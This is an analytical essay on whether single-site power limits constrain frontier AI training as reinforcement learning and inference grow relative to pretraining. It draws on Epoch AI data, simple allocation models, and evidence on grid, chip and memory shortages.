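Anthropic's figures are the more reliable of the two because they come from a securities filing and cover 2026. They do not support a general claim that serving customers takes a growing share of computing. The fourth premise holds only if RL, internal use and experiments make up the difference.

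### Computing outside the largest laboratories

The five developers with the most computing for frontier models are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Together they probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest runs Google's and Meta's recommendation systems, serves cloud customers or belongs to smaller developers.

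This matters for any claim about AI computing as a whole, such as that inference takes two thirds of it. Suppose the five laboratories had 45% of the world's AI computing and used 40% of theirs to serve users. For inference to take two thirds of the world total, it would have to take almost 90% of everyone else's computing. That is possible, because companies with recommendation systems run them constantly. But most of the inference in that total would be at companies that never wanted to pretrain a frontier model, so the total would be weak evidence about whether the site limit binds the companies that do.

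Even the total computing used by Google DeepMind and Meta is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (a count that converts other chips into H100s), mainly because Google doesn't disclose how much of its computing DeepMind uses.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the growth of RL

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including RL. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and it took far less additional computing because post-training started so small. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance about tenfold. For example,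 a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first model in the GPT series to use less training computing than its predecessor, although OpenAI's total computing for development, including experiments, was probably higher. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. Doing the same on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments, RL tasks and time, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, believes OpenAI was dismayed that GPT-4.5 coded worse than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

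These explanations don't mention a shortage of power at one site, and the main obstacle seems to have been a shortage of total computing. According to Transformer, a GPT-5 that continued the old trend would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. At 30% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that would take about 390,000 H100s for 100 days. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 at 386,000 H100-equivalents. Even if every chip had been on one campus, OpenAI would have had to stop serving users and doing all other research for over three months.

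As RL grows, more of the work of training a model can be done outside the campus. Rollouts took about 80% of RL's computing in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, and Fireworks also estimates their share at about 80%. The table applies that share to GPU time.

| RL's GPU time, relative to pretraining | Share of the two together that can run elsewhere |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% |
| Equal | 40% |
| 3 times | 60% |
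| 10 times | 73% |

RL may have moved down this table quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL that began at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it in eight months. Growth that fast can't continue for long, because once the two are equal, tripling RL doubles total training compute.

Comparisons of RL with pretraining also depend on whether compute is measured in operations or GPU-hours. Denain and Wu assume that GPUs reach 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining. For RL, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Taking the middle of each range, RL would need two to seven times as many GPU-hours as pretraining for the same number of operations. If a laboratory says it used "as much compute" for RL as for pretraining and means operations, then RL took most of the chips' time and probably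 most of the electricity.

### Whether pretraining is growing again

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training computing than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that the gains from RL that take little computing would run out and that OpenAI would have many more chips. It also listed reasons for doubt, including shortages of RL tasks and good pretraining data.

The forecast covers total training computing, and Epoch AI notes that the growth could come from pretraining or RL. The fourth premise depends on which it is. If GPT-6 used ten times as much computing as GPT-5 and nearly all of the increase was RL, most of that increase could run at many sites. A larger total alone therefore wouldn't show that pretraining had started growing again.

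The 2026 spending figures don't separate pretraining from other R&D, so they don't show how much of the growth went to pretraining. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Budgets growing at this pace would let a company pretrain much larger models while spending a smaller share on pretraining. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so a pause in the growth of pretraining needn't mean that a company lacked power or lost interest in larger models.

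### The largest run's share of the fleet

Annual spending understates how much power a big run needs while it lasts. A run that takes 30% of a company's power for 100 days uses only about 8% of the company's energy for the year, but the site must be able to supply the full 30% during the run.

GPT-4.5 shows how much larger a training run's share of a company's power can be than its share of the year's computing. At about 1,450 watts per H100, including other computing equipment, its cluster would have drawn 58 to 145 MW. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later. It therefore had perhaps 0.35 GW in the middle of 2024, when the run was probably under way. On these estimates, the run took 17% to 42% of OpenAI's power, while all the year's final runs together used only 7% of its computing budget.

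By the end of 2025 OpenAI's fleet had reached 1.9 GW, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. xAI's record-setting Grok 4 run used about 5e26 FLOP, which OpenAI could have matched in 100 days with about 11% of its fleet, or some 210 MW. That is probably a smaller share of its power than GPT-4.5 took, because OpenAI's chip count had grown much faster than the largest training runs.

The site limit stops binding when a developer's largest run needs a smaller share of its computing than its largest site holds. According to Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of Anthropic's total of about 1.19 million. The campus therefore held roughly 40% of Anthropic's computing, or between 27% and 56% given the uncertainty in the total. The site limit would have bound Anthropic only if it had wanted to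 use more than that share of its computing for a single pretraining run.

SpaceXAI built the giant Colossus 2 data center and now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that urgently wanted a larger pretraining run would probably keep its biggest sites for itself. The rentals therefore suggest that a shortage of power at one site wasn't what limited SpaceXAI's own models, although the company may have needed the money.

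The largest training run's share of the fleet could rise again. Epoch AI says the compute used by the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, while OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If both rates continued and the largest run began at 11% of the fleet, its share would grow by a quarter each year and reach 40% in almost six years. If the fleet only tripled each year, the rate at which OpenAI's computing budget is due to grow in 2026, the share would reach 40% in about two and a half years.

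## Whether electricity still limits the growth of capability

If more of the work that makes AI more capable can run at many sites, a developer that can't get a bigger campus can still make progress with power from elsewhere. The main constraint then shifts from the power available at a single site toward the total power across all the developer's sites. How far it shifts depends on whether RL and inference can replace pretraining or only add to it.

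### A model with two limits

Suppose a developer divides its power among pretraining (p), RL (r) and inference (i), all in gigawatts and all running at the same time. Together they can't use more than the fleet limit F:

p + r + i ≤ F

Pretraining has to fit within the site limit S, which counts sites that can pretrain one model together as one. The RL trainer, which takes about a fifth of RL's power, competes with pretraining for this room:

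p + 0.2r ≤ S

Rollouts and inference can go anywhere.

A hypothetical company, Mixed, has a 1 GW campus and another 1 GW spread over forty 25 MW sites, so S is 1 and F is 2. We assume for now that it trains the best model it can and serves customers with the remaining power.

Pretraining and RL are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. In the simplest case, model quality depends on the sum p + kr, where k is the value of a gigawatt of RL relative to a gigawatt of pretraining. Even if quality rises more slowly as this sum grows, the best way to split the power stays the same.

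If k is 1.5, Mixed should use all 2 GW for RL on a model it has already pretrained. The trainer takes only 0.4 GW of the campus, so the site limit doesn't bind. If k is 0.5, Mixed should pretrain as much as it can without leaving any power idle. Rollouts then fill the small sites, the trainer takes 0.25 GW of the campus, and pretraining gets the other 0.75 GW. Another 100 MW would raise the sum by 0.1 at the campus and by about 0.04 at the small sites.

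Suppose pretraining and RL are complements, so that each gigawatt of pretraining needs m gigawatts of RL and any power beyond that ratio is wasted. If m is 1, Mixed's best split would be 1 GW on each, but pretraining and the trainer would then need 1.2 GW of campus. The campus limits it to 0.83 GW of each, which leaves 0.33 GW of its small sites for customers. If m is 3, the best split is 0.5 GW of pretraining and 1.5 GW of RL, and pretraining and the trainer need only 0.8 GW of the campus.

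| How pretraining and RL combine | Pretraining | RL | Left for customers | Extra power that would improve the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes, k = 1.5 | 0 | 2 GW | 0 | Anywhere |
| Substitutes, k = 0.5 | 0.75 GW | 1.25 GW | 0 | Anywhere, but mostly at the campus |
| Complements, m = 1 | 0.83 GW | 0.83 GW | 0.33 GW | Only at the campus |
| Complements, m = 3 | 0.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 0 | Anywhere |

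With complements, the site limit binds when

(1 + 0.2m) ÷ (1 + m) > S ÷ F

For Mixed, S ÷ F is 0.5, so the site limit binds if m is below about 1.7. Needing some pretraining doesn't by itself make the site limit bind, because a model that needs a lot of RL for each unit of pretraining will use up the company's total power first.

A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 gives a rough estimate of m. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord interprets it as showing that RL had come to use about as much computing as pretraining. If the chart counts operations, m measured in power could be between 2 and 7, because GPUs run further below their peak speed in RL than in pretraining. Mixed would then have spare power at its campus.

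### Two imagined worlds

In a world called Scattered, no site can have more than 1 GW, but a developer can have as many sites as it likes. In a world called Concentrated, a developer has one 10 GW campus and no power anywhere else. The table shows the best each developer could do if it used all its power for training.

| How pretraining and RL combine | Scattered | Concentrated | Concentrated's lead |
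| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complements, m = 1 | 0.83 GW of each | 5 GW of each | 6 times |
| Complements, m = 3 | 0.63 GW pretraining, 1.9 GW RL | 2.5 GW pretraining, 7.5 GW RL | 4 times |
| Substitutes, k = 1.5 | 5 GW RL | 10 GW RL | 2 times |

The developer in Concentrated trains the better model in all three cases. Even if RL is worth more than pretraining, the developer in Scattered can't use more than 5 GW for it, because at 5 GW the trainer already fills the 1 GW site. If developers learned to split the trainer across sites, this limit would disappear.

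Concentrated has to serve customers with the same 10 GW it uses for training. If customers used half of it, each of its leads would halve, and in the last row it would have no lead. Scattered can serve any number of customers without slowing its training, and it can let its model reason for much longer on each request. By a rule of thumb that Ord takes from two earlier studies, a 1,000-fold increase in inference is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in training. Offsetting a sixfold lead in training would then take about 15 times as much inference. To match each gigawatt that Concentrated used for customers, Scattered would need 15 GW, or 600 sites of 25 MW, with about $225 billion of racks. Power wouldn't prevent that, but the cost probably would.

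The real world in late 2026 has sites about as large as Scattered's, but it doesn't have Scattered's unlimited supply of small ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, puts the New Carlisle campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle may not have passed a gigawatt. Epoch AI expects the largest site by 2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW.

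### Reasoning may need a larger pretrained model

One objection is that RL and long reasoning work well only on a large pretrained model. If so, the developer would need a bigger pretraining run for each new generation, however much RL it could do at other sites.

There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that models are rapidly getting better at solving problems in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning, and that RL doesn't seem to be the cause. Epoch AI also suspects that models below a certain size can't become strong general agents, however developers train them. It ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and concluded that 100 more tries would not let the model solve many more of them. Repeated attempts therefore couldn't make up for a weaker model.

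The evidence on the other side comes from models with similar or smaller amounts of pretraining. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Less than a month later, it released R1, a reasoning model made by doing RL on V3's base model. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number, V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. Non-reasoning models had been taking a year to gain that many points. R1 also beat GPT-4.5, a far larger model without this kind of RL, which scored 137.6.

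R1 shows that RL can replace a good deal of pretraining once the base model is large enough, but not that a developer can keep improving the same base model forever. Leading developers probably need a better base from time to time, but that doesn't always require a bigger campus. A GB200 does about 1.7 times as much computing per watt as an H100, so the same site can train a larger model after an upgrade. A developer can also link several sites for pretraining, which raises S.

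### What RL buys

Ord mainly argues that RL gives poor returns and seemed to need little compute only because developers started with so little of it. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. When the model used 100 times as much inference, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much RL, the score rose from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL.

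Later models fit the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much RL as o1 and could match o1's results with about a third as many tokens, so a tenfold increase in RL had about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference.

Ord estimates that matching the gain from one full GPT generation, which used to take 100 times as much pretraining, would take a million times as much RL. When RL was 1% of pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL added 9% to the cost of training. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase makes training cost 5.5 times as much. Ord thinks the large developers were close to this point in late 2025 and could get another jump or two from RL before it became too expensive.

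These exchange rates can go into the model. Suppose each tenfold increase in a type of computing adds a fixed amount to capability. On Ord's rates, a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth three units, in inference two, and in RL one:

capability = 3 log p + 2 log i + log r

Capability is highest when the developer divides its power in the same proportions, 3 to 2 to 1, so Mixed should use 1 GW for pretraining, 0.67 GW for inference and 0.33 GW for RL. Its campus would need 1.07 GW, and the site limit would only just bind. If its fleet were 4 GW and its campus stayed the same, Mixed would want 2 GW for pretraining, and the site limit would bind tightly.

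Ord expects most future gains from this kind of training to come from longer reasoning, which can run anywhere. But if he is right about the returns, pretraining is still the most valuable use of an extra gigawatt until it takes half of a developer's power.

Epoch AI replies that the data on RL are too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure. The slopes come from a few points on charts that OpenAI published without full details. Better methods can also make RL much more effective. In one smaller-scale study, an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL computing efficiently when RL was a tiny part of the training budget. Developers have probably improved their methods since then, particularly by building better and more varied tasks.

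Doubling the value of RL in the formula changes the best proportions to 3, 2 and 2. Mixed would then use 0.86 GW for pretraining and 0.57 GW for each of the others, and its campus would need 0.97 GW, slightly below the site limit. So whether the site limit binds a company like Mixed depends on the value of RL, which outsiders can't estimate to within a factor of two. The exchange rate between pretraining and inference is nearly as uncertain, since one of Ord's two sources for it is a study of board games.

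### What inference buys

Epoch AI's benchmark on open mathematics problems is a better test of what more inference can do, because the costs are public. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 unsolved problems from the collection of Paul Erdős's problems that Bloom maintains. Bloom picked the ones he found most interesting and difficult. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each system got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

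Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while two earlier OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
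| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

More spending did lead to more solutions. Problem 1, about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, dates from 1931, and Astra solved it only with a budget above $300. Problems 548 and 571 each took several attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in three has an 87% chance of solving it within five attempts.

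Returns fell quickly, however. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each, although some of that money was spent solving problems 74 and 126 again. Another 172 attempts on 56 other problems produced no solutions. If those problems were about equally hard, Astra's chance of solving one in a single attempt was probably below 2%.

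The five solutions needed very little power. If all $220,000 had been spent renting GB200s at $3 an hour, it would have bought about 73,000 GPU-hours, which a 25 MW site with 9,000 GPUs could supply in about eight hours. A developer with a strong model can get the best possible answers to a few hard questions from a small site, though it would need a large fleet to give millions of people answers of that quality.

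The low cost also depends on training that someone has already paid for. In August 2026 OpenAI used Astra to solve ten other open problems, and the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the $2,000 price of the result leaves out the failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. The four other models in the Erdős test had the same budget as Astra and solved nothing, so inference was worth much more on the better model. Inference and training are therefore at least partly complements.

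Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Without knowing how much OpenAI spent on each problem, including the ones it failed to solve, outsiders can't tell how much of this came from a better model and how much from more inference.

### Customers and research compete for power

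Inference takes money and power every time someone uses a model, while training happens once. Ord points out that the first reasoning models needed about 30 times as many tokens to get most of their gains. If a company served its users with 0.1 GW and all of them switched to answers 30 times as long, it would need 3 GW, which could leave too little power for research.

This would make the site limit less important. If each gigawatt of pretraining needs a gigawatt of RL, Mixed has 0.33 GW left over that it can't use for training. Once customers take more than that, training has to shrink and the campus is no longer full. If customers used 0.8 GW, Mixed would have 0.6 GW each for pretraining and RL, and the campus would need only 0.72 GW. The fleet limit would then hold back its model.

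A company with a large fleet can still be limited by the power available at a single site. According to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW of computing by 2030. Suppose half of that served customers and the largest site OpenAI could use was 2.3 GW. When pretraining and RL are complements, the site limit would bind if each gigawatt of pretraining needed less than about 3.5 GW of RL.

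The 30-fold increase in tokens is also temporary for any given task. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, a small OpenAI model needed 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of FrontierMath right. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost a third as much. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a 30-fold increase would disappear in one and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that the trend could slow, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

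Customers also pay for the next round of power and chips. A company that stopped serving them this year to free up power for training a larger model would have less money next year.

### If there isn't enough power in total

Dividing work among sites doesn't increase the total supply of electricity. If the whole grid is short of power, even a developer whose work can be divided perfectly has to stop growing.

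TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* describes a November 2026 report by the insurance broker Howden. US data centers' demand for power has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while the grid has grown by only 2% a year. The tenfold gap in the headline seems to compare these growth rates. It doesn't mean that data centers need ten times as much electricity as they can get.

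The figures are still worrying. Data centers accounted for about 5% of the grid's capacity in 2025, so 19% growth would take up about another 1% of capacity each year, half of the grid's total growth. If both rates continued, data centers would take all of the growth by about 2030. Howden estimates that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power from other sources to keep expanding without using more of the grid. On-site gas turbines are the most common alternative, but TechRadar says natural gas has become more expensive because of the conflict in the Middle East.

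AI is growing faster than data centers as a whole. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, and that AI's power capacity was roughly 30 GW, comparable to New York State's peak demand. That doubling rate is a factor of 3.3 a year. If chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, AI's power needs would grow 2.3-fold a year and pass 160 GW in two years. Even if only half of the additional 130 GW were in the United States, that half would use up most of the 76 GW that the US grid could supply to data centers that accept brief power cuts.

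Growth that fast probably can't last, however developers divide their work. But some of the apparent demand isn't real. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) reports that requests for grid connections in Britain rose from 41 GW to 125 GW and that much of this was speculative. A shortage of total power would also hold back centralized training as much as inference. Developers with divisible work would still have an advantage, because they could use blocks of power too small for a campus.

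A fixed supply of power wouldn't stop progress completely. If the energy needed for a given result keeps falling, partly because models need fewer tokens and chips become more efficient, the same power will produce more each year. Progress would still be slower than if the power supply also grew.

### If chips or memory run out first

Power limits a company only if it has chips to plug in. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that shortages of memory and of packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one component, were limiting the supply of AI chips. By November, according to Fakti, AMD's chief executive said that demand exceeded supply, and Micron had sold more than 75% of the memory it would deliver in its 2027 financial year.

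Howden expects new factories to ease the shortage by late 2027 or early 2028, but Forss, in an opinion piece, thinks memory could be critically short until perhaps 2030. If Howden is right, chips may be the tighter limit for another year or so, and power after that.

A warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports Howden's view. According to Fakti, he said that several chipmakers were planning to sell to the same few customers, who faced physical limits on how fast they could build data centers. Altman buys chips, so he has an interest in persuading suppliers that they will have to compete for his orders. But Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were searching for small data centers, which also supports Howden's view, because companies with no chips to install wouldn't be in a hurry to rent space.

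A chip shortage makes the site limit less likely to bind. If Mixed had chips for only 1.5 GW and each gigawatt of pretraining needed a gigawatt of RL, it would use 0.75 GW for each. Its campus would need 0.9 GW, and 0.5 GW of power elsewhere would be idle. More power at any site wouldn't help until more chips arrived. A memory shortage could hurt inference and rollouts more than pretraining, because GPUs spend most of their time waiting for memory when they generate text. A company that had to use chips with slower memory might use them more efficiently for pretraining.

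### What the rise in capability shows

Epoch AI estimates that the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In a separate estimate, it dates the acceleration to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. During this period, no AI site had much more than a gigawatt of power, and most of the time the largest had far less.

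This shows that capability could rise quickly without multi-gigawatt sites, but the size of the largest site may still have mattered, because that site kept growing. In August 2024 the largest AI data center had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, and by May 2026 the largest had about 760,000, according to Epoch AI. The largest site's computing capacity doubled every seven months, as fast as the world's total AI computing capacity. The limit on site size therefore didn't tighten relative to total capacity, and nobody knows how fast the index would have risen if it had.

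The difference between 14 and 6 points a year also reflects more than what RL and long reasoning added. Once reasoning models did better, developers put their best data and researchers into them, which would have slowed the other models' improvement in any case.

xAI's first Colossus was the largest AI data center from September 2024 until New Carlisle passed it in June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus was the largest for parts of 2026. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made all the reasoning models that set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, slightly below the 147.5 that OpenAI's o3-pro had reached a month earlier. In July 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154.3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1.

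Having the largest site was therefore not enough to produce the best model, nor was it always necessary. Companies also differ in their data, methods and staff. A large site may run many jobs at once, so its size is a poor guide to how much power went into any one model.
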